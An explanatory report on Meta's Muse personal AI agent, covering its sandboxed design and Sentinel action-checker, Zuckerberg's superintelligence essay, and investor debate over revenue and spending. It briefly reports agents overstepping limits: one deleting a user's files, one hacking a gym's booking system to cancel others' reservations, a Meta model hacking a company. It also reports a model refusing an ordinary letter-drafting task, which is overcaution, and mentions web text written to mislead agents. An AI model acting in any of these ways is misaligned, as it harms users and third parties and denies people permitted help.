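# Muse in Meta's personal-superintelligence strategy and revenue plans

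## What Muse is and how Meta earns its money

Muse is a personal AI agent from Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. An AI agent is software that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. In ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), the Associated Press reporter Barbara Ortutay explained that a chatbot helps a person draft a reply to an email, while an agent can in theory read the email, work out what the person might want to say and send the reply.

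Meta launched Muse, its personal AI agent, in the United States on 8 September 2026. A month earlier, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, had published a 6,500-word essay on what he calls personal superintelligence, meaning very capable AI that works for each individual's own goals. Alexandr Wang leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, which builds the agent and its underlying models. In Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, Wang described Muse as an early but big step towards Zuckerberg's goal. Meta gets nearly all its revenue from advertising, but Muse carries no ads, so any money Muse itself earns has to come from a kind of business in which Meta has little experience.

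### The agent and the models

Meta uses the name Muse for both a family of AI models and the agent, so news about one is easy to mistake for news about the other. A model is a trained system that takes in text or images and produces an output. The agent is a product that combines a model with a chat window, memory, a web browser and a set of permissions.

Muse Spark, the model that powered the Muse agent at launch, is about five months older than the agent. Meta was already describing its safety tests of the model in April 2026. According to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Muse Spark accepts text, images and speech, up to 262,000 tokens at a time (a token is a small unit of text, often a piece of a word), and anyone could use it for free in the Meta AI app. People could therefore talk to Muse Spark through Meta AI, the company's separate chatbot,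 for months before Muse existed.

On 2 September, six days before the agent's launch, Meta released an update that performs better at coding and multi-step tasks. Wang said in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) that the improvements would help with personal agents. Meta's website for developers also offers Muse Image, which makes pictures; Muse Voice Transcribe, which turns speech into text; and Muse Code, a coding tool.

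Meta released Muse Wonder to the public a week before its quarterly results of 21 October, according to Gerut (2026) in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. Gerut notes that it is Meta's first frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models at the time. In the statement accompanying the results, *Meta Reports Third Quarter 2026 Results* (Meta, 2026), Zuckerberg listed "Muse and Muse Wonder" as separate milestones. The release of Wonder did not by itself change what Muse users were using. On 7 December, Vegvari (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union*, still described the agent as running on Muse Spark.

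### How Muse buys a gift

Suppose a user wants to buy a birthday present for no more than $60 for a sister who has taken up pottery. The user types this as an ordinary message in the Muse app or WhatsApp. Muse stores details from earlier conversations, so it may already have the sister's birthday or address. Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse*, uses the example of a dinner party, for which Muse suggests a menu, accounts for the friends' dietary restrictions, and then sends the invitations.

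Muse works on a virtual machine, a software-simulated computer in a data centre. Each user gets their own, which Meta calls Muse Secure VM. It holds the agent, the user's data and the login details for any service the user chooses to connect, such as Gmail or Google Calendar. Other people's agents cannot reach it. Muse uses the machine's browser much as a person would, opening shop pages and filling in forms, and the user can watch. Because this runs in Meta's cloud and not on the phone, Muse keeps working after the user closes the app. It sends a message when it has found something or needs a decision.

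Anything Muse sends from that machine to the internet must first pass through Sentinel, a second program that runs on the same machine but is separated from Muse at the system level. Sentinel allows each action, blocks it or refers it to the user. According to the technology news site SiliconANGLE, Sentinel tries to match each action to an existing policy that authorises it. In the pottery example, a visit to a shop's page would probably match a permission that the user gave earlier, but Muse would have to check with the user before placing an order, because Meta requires this for purchases.

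Sentinel controls Muse's access to the outside world because Muse can misinterpret the many web pages it reads, and some pages may contain text written to mislead it. If Muse controlled its own access, one such mistake could lead to a payment or a leaked document. With Sentinel in between, any action that results from a mistake must first pass a check that Muse does not control.

Users can set narrow permissions. They can let Muse read their email but not send any, and they can limit a permission to a single task, service, transaction or period of time. But Meta did not want Muse to ask for approval at every small step. Its executives told Axios that people who face too many requests begin to approve them by reflex. Muse therefore goes ahead with lower-risk actions that the user has already authorised and asks before taking sensitive ones. It also keeps a record of everything it has done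 and plans to do, which the user can see. Meta had an example of the danger from one of its own employees, Summer Yue, who had posted that a different agent, OpenClaw, deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email.

Once the user has approved the present, Muse pays through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. Link generates a single-use card number for Muse to enter at the shop's checkout, which hides the user's real card details from both Muse and the shop. Link also covers eligible purchases against loss and damage and offers free returns. At launch, Meta promised to add another payment option, Shop Pay, and support for the password manager 1Password, which would let Muse sign in to the user's existing accounts.

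In this account of its own design, Meta assumes that the shop accepts the agent, but some businesses will not. The restaurant-booking service Resy has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

### Launch and availability

Meta first offered Muse only to people aged 18 and over in the United States. They could use it on iPhones, Android phones, the web and WhatsApp, with support for Meta's AI glasses to follow. Muse is free for most purposes, and paid plans cost $20 and $100 a month. It became available in Canada on 18 September, ten days after the US launch (Blake, 2026, *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada*). The United Kingdom followed in November, and Meta announced the European Union launch on 7 December in *Meet Muse* (2026).

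The one large user figure that Meta has given came on 21 October, when Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026), the Associated Press story that carried this number, wrongly dates the launch to August. The agency's own launch report is dated 8 September, and Zuckerberg's essay appeared in August. The correct date makes the early growth look somewhat faster, since Muse reached 10 million accounts in about six weeks.

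### Where Meta's revenue comes from

Meta offers its apps for free and earns money by selling businesses advertising space in them. According to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), advertising brought in $63.06 billion of the company's $64.60 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or almost 98%.

Of the remaining $1.5 billion or so, Reality Labs, the division for virtual and augmented reality, brought in $443 million, according to 杨 (2026) in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*, a report for the Chinese outlet DoNews. Meta's accounts label the other $1.1 billion or so "other revenue", meaning what the apps and related services earned from sources besides advertising. Subscriptions to Muse would most naturally belong there. The third-quarter figure is poor evidence about them, though, because Muse was available for only the last 23 days of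 the quarter and other revenue was growing quickly before Muse existed. Other revenue was $1.01 billion for April to June, up from $583 million a year earlier, according to Meta (2026) in *Meta Reports Second Quarter 2026 Results*.

Meta's advertising revenue is the number of advertisements it shows multiplied by their average price. In the third quarter it showed 10% more advertisements than a year before and charged 14% more for each, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Allowing for rounding, these two increases account for the 26% rise in advertising revenue (1.10 × 1.14 = 1.254). An average of 3.64 billion people used at least one of Meta's apps each day in September, only 3% more than a year earlier. Those users are already more than two-fifths of the world's population, so Meta cannot count on new users for much of its future growth and has to earn more from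 existing ones.

Analysts measure this as average revenue per user (ARPU), which is revenue over a stated period divided by the number of users. Dividing Meta's third-quarter revenue by its daily users in September gives about $17.75 per person for the quarter, or just under $6 a month. The quarterly figure a year earlier was about $14.50. These are worldwide averages, so they are a weak guide to what Meta earns from a user in any one country.

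### Capital expenditure and free cash flow

Much of the argument about Muse concerns the cost of the computers that run it and its underlying models. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on things that last for years, such as servers and data centres. If a gym buys treadmills for $100,000 and expects them to last five years, its capex this year is $100,000. Its profit for the year falls by only $20,000, because accountants spread the cost over the five years and call each year's share depreciation.

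Free cash flow is the cash that a business generates from its operations minus capital expenditure, without spreading that expenditure over several years. If the gym collects $80,000 more from members in a year than it pays out in wages, rent and other running costs, it reports a profit of $60,000 after depreciation. But it also paid $100,000 for the treadmills that year, so its free cash flow is minus $20,000, which it must take from savings or borrow.

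Meta was in a similar position in the third quarter, when its operations generated $32.79 billion in cash and its capital expenditure was $34.91 billion. Free cash flow was minus $2.12 billion, compared with plus $10.63 billion a year earlier. Meta still reported a net profit of $9.86 billion, after a $9.89 billion charge for a legal settlement with American states over teenagers' mental health.

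Meta's capital expenditure figure includes principal payments on finance leases. Under a finance lease, a company pays for equipment in instalments while using it. Meta counts these payments because it needs the equipment whether it buys it outright or leases it.

Meta is currently paying for equipment much faster than it is charging the cost against profit. In the second quarter it recorded $31.08 billion of capital expenditure but only $6.36 billion of depreciation and amortisation (the equivalent charge for assets such as patents). Most of this spending will therefore reduce its profits in later years, however much Muse earns. Muse is far from the only reason for the spending, which Meta expected in October to reach $135–145 billion for all of 2026. Zuckerberg said in July that AI was already "accelerating our core business", which is advertising.

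A new product has to grow very large to make a difference beside figures this large. A tenth of Meta's third-quarter advertising revenue is $6.3 billion, nearly six times what its apps and services earned from everything else that quarter. Wang expects the free version to meet the needs of the vast majority of Muse's users. Subscriptions from heavy users would help cover the computing costs, and Meta is looking into ways to earn money from commerce. Investors, analysts and Meta's executives disagree about whether an agent that most people use for free can become a large business alongside advertising.

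## Meta's case for giving everyone a personal agent

Zuckerberg makes both a political and a commercial case for Muse. He expects AI to surpass human ability within a few years, and he thinks everyone else would be worse off if only a small group had it. He therefore wants each person to have an agent that works towards their own goals. He thinks Meta is the company best placed to supply these agents because its apps already reach billions of people, and Muse is the first such agent. He expects the agents to get more done for users and businesses by working together as their number grows. He also expects Meta to collect a fee on the resulting sales.

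He made this case over fifteen months in a letter, a newspaper article, an essay and two calls with financial analysts. He didn't mention revenue in the letter, but he spent much of his part of the last call, in October 2026, discussing it.

### Who should control superintelligence

Meta's letter *Personal Superintelligence* is dated 30 July 2025, more than a year before Meta launched Muse. In it, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was in sight. He thought the open question was what people would use it for. He wrote that others in the industry, whom he did not name, wanted to direct it centrally "towards automating all valuable work", and that humanity would then live on a dole.

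Zuckerberg countered this by pointing out that 200 years ago, 90% of people were farmers growing food to survive. Technology gradually freed most of them to spend more time on culture, relationships and pursuits of their own choosing. He expects AI to continue this trend, with people spending less time in productivity software and more time creating things and connecting with each other. The most useful AI would then be one that knows its user well, and people would reach it mainly through glasses that see and hear what the user sees and hears. This future would also suit Meta's products, which include such glasses and apps for connecting with other people.

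A year later, Zuckerberg was writing more about power than about leisure. According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), he wrote in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July that the defining question was who would have access to superintelligence, not whether it would exist. He expanded the article into an essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August. In *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, Griffin and Wagner (2026) interpreted the essay as a challenge to the vision of rival AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, though Zuckerberg named neither.

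His main reason for trusting individuals is that nobody has found a single right answer to what makes a good life. He thinks the history of democracy and economics suggests that people do best when they decide for themselves. He adds that many great inventions came from outsiders, such as the Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop. If superintelligence is chiefly a tool for invention, as he believes, giving it to more people should produce more inventions.

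He applies the same reasoning to jobs. AI can replace what workers do, and it can also make individuals capable of more. He argues that whether employment suffers depends on which happens faster. He expects a much harder transition if the companies that concentrate on automating office work take the lead. If everyone has a capable agent, people may learn to do new things before their present jobs change. He also argues that computing power will always be limited, so it would be a waste to use chips to replace an existing worker when AI could use them to invent something very valuable. He offers this as a possibility and mentions "recent statistics" in its favour without identifying them.

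Meta gives consumers a higher priority than its rivals do, but it also sells automation. On the July call (*Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call*, 2026), Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, praised an AI agent that the Brazilian car rental company Movida uses to take bookings on WhatsApp. Movida reported that the agent resolved 85% of conversations without human help. Zuckerberg said on the same call that selling AI to businesses was a "very, very large opportunity".

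### Wide distribution as a form of safety

Much of the essay concerns the dangers of AI. AI companies usually discuss these in terms of alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the aims that people intend for it. Zuckerberg argues that nobody could align a single superintelligence with all of humanity, because people want incompatible things and the system would have to favour some people's values over others'. He would rather have many agents with different owners that compete with and restrain each other, much as people and institutions do in a democracy.

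For example, he argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even with a bad case. If everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now, when one side can often afford much better lawyers. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to find and fix the weaknesses in their own systems.

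The lawyer is the easier example because both sides argue in one court under the same rules. Someone attacking a computer network needs to find only one weakness, while its defenders have to deal with all of them, so giving both sides equal tools may not make the contest equal. Zuckerberg writes that defenders must always have more power and resources than the people they guard against, and he expects law enforcement and the military to have more computing power and sometimes better models. He also wants AI companies to give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it can repair critical systems before the public gets access. The subject was awkward for Meta because one of its models had hacked another company days before the essay appeared, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*.

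Zuckerberg's argument is weakest on biological weapons, because one person's agent can do little to stop another person from releasing a pathogen. He says people should be humble about this risk because there are few precedents, and notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so. He proposes controls on dangerous physical materials and faster approval of new treatments, and says he would change course if examples of harm appeared.

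Zuckerberg's case also includes open models, which anyone can download, run and modify. In the 2025 letter he had said that Meta would need to be careful about what it released openly. In the essay he calls openness a protection against centralisation and promises that Meta will resume releasing some open models. He also argues that more people can examine open software, so they find and fix more of its flaws. As an example, he says Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, relied on open models to repair weaknesses during a recent security incident. By October Meta had released two open models, Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open.

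Muse distributes power less completely than an open model does, because it runs in Meta's data centres and its users depend on Meta to keep providing it. A person with an open model can keep using it whatever its maker decides. Zuckerberg offers two safeguards. Meta plans a fully private mode in which even its staff cannot see a user's information, and its independent directors will approve the safety criteria for new models and check each release against them. He writes that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence.

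Zuckerberg also wants companies to redefine alignment so that an agent shares its user's goals and values, within legal and safety limits, rather than those of the company that built it. He complains that one leading model refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. People will not hand over sensitive tasks to an agent that might act against them, so a company that wants billions of users has a commercial reason to align its agents with those users.

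He goes further and writes that if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, AI companies will have solved the problem of aligning AI with individuals' interests. This inference is weaker, because although people may well refuse an agent they distrust, they can also trust one whose faults they cannot see. Wide use would be good evidence that people trust their agents, but poorer evidence that the agents are trustworthy.

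Zuckerberg also makes a safety argument for Meta's data centres. He expects AI systems to become able to improve themselves, and any company that gives them no computing power for this to fall behind. But a system that learned to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same power supply could outweigh everyone else combined. He therefore wants Meta and like-minded companies to build enough computing capacity to use some for self-improving AI and still devote the large majority to people's own goals. If he is right, building data centres and spreading personal agents both help prevent any one system from dominating.

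### An agent for each person

Zuckerberg's examples of a personal agent are mostly modest. His own agent monitors his sleep, watches him exercise and gives him feedback. It also plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter at weekends and orders the ingredients. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune on the day the essay appeared, called this a more domestic vision than that of the other leading AI companies, which were releasing agents to automate work.

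Mark Shmulik, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, asked on the July call whether consumers would ever use AI as intensively as programmers do. He said that people come home from Silicon Valley and tell their parents they are using AI wrong, as a glorified search tool. Meta's chief executive replied that agents succeeded first in coding because programmers tolerate tools that take effort to set up, and because coding happens entirely on a computer, which makes it easier to train a model for. He said early personal agents also needed a lot of fiddling, and might seem magical at first and then break down. An agent for billions of people would have to be simple and "just work", he said.

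Zuckerberg called it "extremely unlikely" that billions of people would not have a personal agent in five years. He argued that Meta should be the company to build them because it is probably the best in the world at scaling a working product to billions of people. He could point to Threads, Meta's text-based social network, which had passed 500 million monthly users. He also expected Meta's messaging apps to become more important as people deal with more agents, and WhatsApp was already where most people used the Meta AI chatbot.

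Zuckerberg also expects an early lead to reinforce itself. As people use an agent, its maker learns what they want from it and can improve it, which attracts more users. He said the field is understandably obsessed with intelligence, but that knowing what users want is really important too, because a personal agent needs a clear picture of its user's life and goals.

Meta has shown that it can put a product in front of a very large number of people. That record is less useful for predicting whether they will give the product access to their email and money, since letting an agent shop requires much more trust than scrolling through Threads.

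### A network of agents

By October Zuckerberg was calling Muse "the product form of this vision". He told analysts in Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that billions of networked Muses would "get more done for people and businesses by working together". Meta therefore wanted to build a large network as quickly as possible.

He did not explain in his opening remarks how the agents would cooperate, but the idea resembles the economics of the telephone. One telephone is useless, and each new subscriber gives all the others one more person to call. Ten telephones can connect 45 pairs of people, and a hundred can connect 4,950. If only one of four friends planning a dinner has Muse, it can message the other three and wait for their replies. If all four have it, their agents could compare calendars and agree on an evening within seconds, and a restaurant's agent could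 confirm the table.

Meta has already started on the business side of such a network. In July, more than a million businesses a week were using its business agents to talk to customers or complete sales. Movida said daily bookings through WhatsApp were 44% higher in a month with its agent than in the same period a year earlier, although some of that growth might have happened anyway. *Meta's Muse AI*, an article by Sunny K S in the Indian magazine Open, sums up Zuckerberg's October answers to analysts as a bargain in which Meta helps people get things done, connects them with businesses and earns from the value created.

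If the network argument is right, every new user makes Muse better for the existing ones, so it makes sense for Meta to give it away and put growth ahead of profit. So far, though, there is little evidence for or against the argument. Zuckerberg said that shopping was the most common use of Muse and that, beyond shopping, the most common connections were to productivity tools and services such as email and calendars. All of these work for someone whose friends don't use Muse. The present design also closes each user's virtual machine to other people's agents, so Meta would need to give agents a controlled way to exchange messages.

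### Growth, revenue and costs

Zuckerberg told analysts in October that people clearly wanted Muse and that Meta now had to gain more users, raise revenue and reduce the cost of computing. He expects billions of people to use Muse eventually, and Meta is building the capacity to serve more than a billion over the next few years.

He listed four sources of revenue. Most people would use Muse for free, and businesses would pay Meta a fee on sales Muse helps bring about. People who want the most advanced models or extra tokens would pay for a subscription. Business owners would subscribe for features that help their businesses grow, and companies would subscribe so their staff could use Muse at work. Users could also choose to let Muse improve the content and ads they see on Meta's other apps.

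*Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) presents the fee on sales as a new source of revenue beyond advertising. But the fee partly resembles Meta's existing business. Zuckerberg said in July that he wanted more of Meta's agent products for businesses to work like its advertising system, in which businesses pay only when Meta gets results for them. A fee on a completed sale fits that description, and it would come from the kind of customer Meta knows best.

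In the essay, he promised people who pay for extra computing power an auction with constantly changing prices, which would give everyone the lowest possible price and direct computing power to whatever people value most. Muse's paid plans launched with fixed monthly prices instead.

Zuckerberg acknowledges that Muse takes a lot of computing power to run, but expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. He says Muse will be profitable once its revenue has grown, and Meta's existing business can pay for Muse's expansion until then. A start-up with the same product would have to raise that money from investors.

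Meta can also use the computers to sell developers and other companies access to its models, or to improve its own recommendations and advertising. In July Zuckerberg said that Meta had received many offers for its computing capacity at well above what it had paid. In October he said he could not forecast exactly how fast each of these businesses would grow. He argued that having several makes it more likely that at least one will do much better than Meta expects.

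### How much Muse could earn from each user

In October, Zuckerberg said that Meta's apps earn "several hundreds of dollars annually" from the average American user, and that he expects Muse to earn even more over time. His reason was how much people were shopping with Muse. More than a quarter of its users were doing so, and their average purchase was over $200. Stripe had to raise credit limits in the first week because people were spending more than expected.

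A few sentences later he clarified that the figure for the apps referred to people who already use Muse. This matters because early users of an agent may be worth more to advertisers than the average American. The benchmark is mostly advertising revenue, since ads account for nearly all of what the apps earn.

It is less clear whether the forecast also includes advertising revenue. Zuckerberg attributed the expected growth to commerce, which suggests that he meant mainly fees from businesses. But he also listed connecting Muse to Meta's advertising as a source of revenue, and did not say whether the forecast includes any extra money from that. Bell (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, understood him to mean that the agent will generate more revenue per user than Meta's apps do.

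Suppose, for illustration, that Meta earns $300 a year in advertising from one user. On Bell's reading, Muse would have to bring in more than $300 by itself, and Meta would earn over $600 from that person if its advertising revenue stayed the same. If the forecast instead included the advertising revenue Meta already earns from that person, $20 in fees would be enough to fulfil it. Zuckerberg's wording fits Bell's reading better, because he said that Muse, rather than its users, would reach the higher level.

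Even on that reading, Muse would need many users to matter to a company of Meta's size. At $300 a year each, the 10 million accounts it had in October would bring in $3 billion a year, which Meta earns from advertising in less than five days. To match a tenth of Meta's advertising revenue at the third-quarter rate, Muse would need about 84 million users at $300 each, equal to roughly a quarter of the American population.

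Meta also cannot expect to earn as much per person worldwide as it could from Americans, though Zuckerberg hopes to reach billions of people. Its worldwide revenue per daily user is about $71 a year at the third-quarter rate, and most of those users live outside the United States. The forecast of several hundred dollars is for Americans, so multiplying it by a billion users would greatly exaggerate what Muse could earn.

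### Support from investors and analysts

Meta's shares rose 2.9% in after-hours trading following its October results, Veiga reported, having gained only 5.7% since the start of the year. Muse may have contributed, but Meta had also beaten analysts' revenue estimates and forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $73–76 billion, with a midpoint above their expectations. A good quarter for advertising could have produced the same rise. Some financial reporters did give Muse the most prominence. Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026) called it the most notable part of the results, and its headline credits Muse with starting a new story about growth from AI.

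Insider Monkey's *Meta's (META) Muse Math* reports that the investment bank Goldman Sachs has described Meta as a stock in transition. The article's headline puts the possible revenue from 10 million paying users at $2.4 billion a year, or $20 a month each. That is $600 million a quarter, a little over half of what Meta's apps and services already earn from sources besides advertising. To reach it, Muse would need as many paying subscribers as it had total accounts in October. Optimism about Muse as a large business therefore depends mostly on the shopping fees that Zuckerberg expects, which Meta has only begun to develop.

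## The case of investors and critics who doubt the plan

Meta's shares rose on the evening of the October results but ended the next day down 7%, according to Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*. Investors and analysts who doubt the plan mostly accept that AI is useful, but ask when Meta will earn back what it spends. Critics of Zuckerberg's August essay ask whether his plan would give ordinary people any power. These critics could be right even if the investors are wrong, since Muse could earn Meta a great deal of money and still leave its users dependent on the company.

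### Spending before revenue

Meta has to pay for data centres years before it can know how much Muse will earn. After the July results, TheStreet Pro, a subscription service whose own portfolio includes Meta shares, cut its rating on them from One to Three. Its article *New Meta Rating as Spending Weighs on Expectations* called Meta a "show me story", meaning that investors now wanted results before they would believe in the plan. The service kept its shares and said they might recover if Meta found a way to ease the burden of its spending, such as leasing out computers, and if prospects for operating profit in the coming quarters improved.

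Meta has only partly met the profit condition. TheStreet Pro calculated that the company needed $41.6 billion of operating profit in the second half of 2026, or $20.8 billion a quarter, to match its total for 2025. *Meta Earnings* (Khan, 2026), an analyst's note for the research firm Morningstar, put Meta's adjusted operating margin for the third quarter at 35%, which implies a profit of about $22.6 billion. The legal settlement over teenagers' mental health reduced that by almost $10 billion.

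Some investors used to complain that Meta had little to show for its spending. Before Muse launched, the bank JPMorgan lowered its rating on Meta from Overweight to Neutral, partly because it could see so little of the company's planned AI products, as Investing.com reported in *JPMorgan downgrades Meta on limited visibility into AI product pipeline*. Now that Meta has a product, the doubts are about what it will earn. Jake Behan, head of capital markets at the investment firm Direxion, wrote on 21 October that Meta still had to prove it could turn Muse into "a meaningful revenue stream". He added that the market was willing to give Zuckerberg some credit for the opportunity, according to MarketWatch's *Meta's stock rises as investors glimpse an opportunity that could dwarf the* (2026).

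The credit-rating agency S&P Global Ratings was more worried. On 30 October it kept Meta's high rating of AA- but changed the outlook from stable to negative, a formal warning of a possible downgrade. It expects free cash flow to stay negative through 2028 and finds it "unclear when" better advertising tools and products such as Muse will bring in more than their rising costs, according to *S&P's negative outlook on Meta underscores the risks of the AI spending* (Estrada, 2026). To be sure of keeping its rating, Meta would have to hold its adjusted debt below roughly one year's operating earnings, but S&P expects the debt to pass that level in 2027. Rating agencies give more weight to what could go wrong than shareholders do, because they advise lenders, who get the same interest however well Muse does.

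Ehsan (2026) reported in *S&P Says Meta Can’t Make Money From AI as Well as Its* that Meta spokesperson Kamran Mumtaz "respectfully" disagreed and said the company saw significant product and business opportunities ahead. His reply gave no date or amount, so it does not answer S&P's point about timing. Meta also declined in October to forecast its capital spending for 2027, so outsiders have to guess how much Muse and the other AI products will need to earn.

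Meta can afford to wait for some time, as Phillips notes that it had more than $82 billion in cash and marketable securities. But Zuckerberg's assurance that the existing business can pay for Muse's expansion looks less complete than it did on the day of the results. Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, expected Meta's future funding to remain a "key focus" for investors. Within days Meta raised $37.5 billion, according to Ehsan, by selling new shares and preferred stock that will convert into shares, so existing shareholders now own a smaller part of whatever Muse earns.

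The share price is poor evidence about Muse. Meta's shares fell 15.2% in October, their worst month in four years, but the share sale was also that month. A few hours before the results, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a $25 billion penalty in a privacy case. Meta plans to appeal. Reuters' *Meta falls as investors balance Muse growth with rising AI costs* (2026) reported that at least 13 brokerages raised their price targets after the same results.

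### Dependence on advertising

Meta responds to complaints about its dependence on advertising by saying that its AI spending already earns a return in that business. In July it said that better models for ranking ads and understanding users had raised clicks on ads by 8.3% and conversions (purchases or other actions that advertisers want) on Facebook by 15.7%. Deutsche Bank analyst Benjamin Black told clients in October that investors increasingly see Meta's computers as a revenue-generating asset.

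The advertising gains are good evidence that the spending has earned something. They are a weaker defence of Muse, because Meta could use AI to choose better advertisements without offering anyone an agent. The gains also did not keep up with costs in the second quarter. Sharma and Kyal (2026) reported in *Meta postQ* that revenue rose 28% to $60.8 billion while expenses rose 55% to $42 billion. Meta took in about $13 billion more than a year earlier and spent about $15 billion more. Some of that extra spending should help it earn more in later years, but investors cannot yet tell how much.

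Even some of Meta's supporters leave Muse's own revenue out of their calculations, so an investor can think the shares are cheap without expecting Muse itself to earn anything. Khan values the shares at $850, compared with a price of about $615 at the end of October, and calls the early use of Muse a sign that Meta's approach to AI is working. Yet his financial model includes no fees from shopping by agents, no AI subscriptions and no revenue from selling AI to companies, all of which he treats as possible extra gains.

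### Renting out the computers

Amazon, Microsoft and Google run cloud businesses, which rent computers to other companies. If one of their own AI products fails, they can still rent out the machines they bought for it. S&P was referring to this difference when it wrote that Meta's ability to make money from AI was "more limited than that of its peers".

Meta has been trying to offset its AI spending by renting out computing capacity. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute, and Wall Street*, relayed a Bloomberg report on 1 July that the company was building a cloud business to sell spare capacity. Later that month, CNN's *Meta in talks to rent some of its billions in AI infrastructure* (2026) described talks about leasing computers to Anthropic. TheStreet Pro mentioned speculation about a two-year deal worth $10 billion. That would bring in $5 billion a year, less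 than 4% of Meta's planned capital expenditure for 2026, but TheStreet Pro thought more such deals could change investors' minds about the spending.

Meta can earn money by leasing out chips that Muse does not need. This is a real answer to S&P, but it may offer less protection than it seems to. If demand for AI falls across the industry, Meta could have too few Muse users and too few customers for its spare chips at the same time. And if Muse does as well as Zuckerberg hopes, Meta will want the chips for itself.

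Meta's lack of an established cloud business makes its position riskier, but investors are also worried about rivals that have one. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had its worst day ever on the stock market in late October, after it reported negative free cash flow for a second quarter in a row, according to Estrada.

### The comparison with virtual reality

Meta named itself after an earlier bet that people would soon spend much of their lives in immersive virtual worlds. In *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, his reply to Zuckerberg's essay, Jeremy Daly, a consultant who helps companies use AI in product development, puts the operating losses of Meta's Reality Labs division at more than $80 billion. In the first quarter of 2026, the division lost $4 billion on revenue of $402 million, according to S&P Global (2026). Sharma and Kyal found that the loss widened in the second quarter.

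Daly says AI is already useful in ways that virtual worlds never were, and he does not conclude that it will fail as well. He argues that Zuckerberg wins shareholders' patience by presenting a technically possible future as imminent. When people then fail to adopt the product, Daly writes, Meta changes its definition of success. Shareholders who lose patience can sell, but they cannot outvote Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of the votes. In October Meta announced a new class of non-voting shares, which it can use to raise more money without weakening his control.

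Meta's best reply is that it can use its data centres for advertising or rent them out if Muse disappoints, whereas years of work on headsets are hard to use for anything else. Muse also costs nothing to try and runs on phones that people already own. The history of Reality Labs is therefore a weak guide to how many people will use Muse, but a better one to how long Zuckerberg might keep spending if they don't. The sums are also larger this time, as Meta's capital expenditure for 2026 alone will exceed all the losses that Daly counts, although much of it buys equipment that will be useful for several years.

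### Whom the vision benefits

Daly calls the August essay "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy". He argues that better advertising is a fine business but cannot justify spending on this scale, so Meta needs a much larger market to show investors. Superintelligence for everyone on Earth is a market large enough to justify almost any amount of spending. He also complains that Zuckerberg uses the word "superintelligence" more than fifty times without defining it or saying what evidence would show that Meta had built it. Without a definition or a test, Meta can present any new feature as progress and leave whatever its models cannot do to a future version.

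The complaint about definitions is stronger than the complaint that Zuckerberg was writing for investors. He may well have been, partly, but a claim can serve his interests and still be true. Without a definition, nobody can check whether Meta is getting closer to its goal. His October forecasts of Muse's revenue and costs were easier to test, but Meta could meet them all without building anything that exceeds human ability.

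The technology news site 404 Media describes the future Zuckerberg envisions as "primarily good for Meta". Its article *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* objects that he never considers that some people may not want an agent working on their hobbies, or that some will use agents badly. One Australian man asked his agent to sign him up for gym classes, and it hacked the gym's booking system and cancelled other people's reservations.

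People who do not want Muse can ignore it, so the first objection is mainly about the size of the market. The gym example is harder for Zuckerberg to answer, because the agent did pursue its user's goal, but at the expense of people who had no say. The legal and safety limits he proposes work only if the agent obeys them, and the other gym members would have needed their own agents, or a better booking system, to protect their places.

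Daly is more interested in how people would divide the gains. He says Zuckerberg's proposed auction for extra computing power would give it to whoever can pay the most. A law firm might outbid a student for an hour of computing even if the student needs it more. Zuckerberg can reply that everyone would still have a free agent. But Daly considers an assistant that plans weekend recipes very different from the computing power needed to discover a drug or fight a major court case, though Zuckerberg calls both "access."

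He makes a similar criticism of Zuckerberg's optimism about farming and jobs. He writes that workers who moved from fields into factories and offices had labour movements, public education and social insurance to help them, and that they had to fight for the eight-hour day. In his account, shorter hours required political action, even if technology may have made them possible.

### One company's computers

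Daly objects that handing out agents would let everyone use superintelligence while Meta kept control. The company would own the computers, write the rules and decide when to change the models. He compares this to giving people terminals connected to "the king's computer".

If a landlord and a tenant both asked Muse to negotiate the rent, each agent would have its own instructions and keep its user's information private, but Meta would have chosen the model behind both. If the company changed how that model assesses a fair rent, both agents' advice could change on the same day. Zuckerberg's comparison with democracy fails on this point, because nobody can change all citizens' opinions at once.

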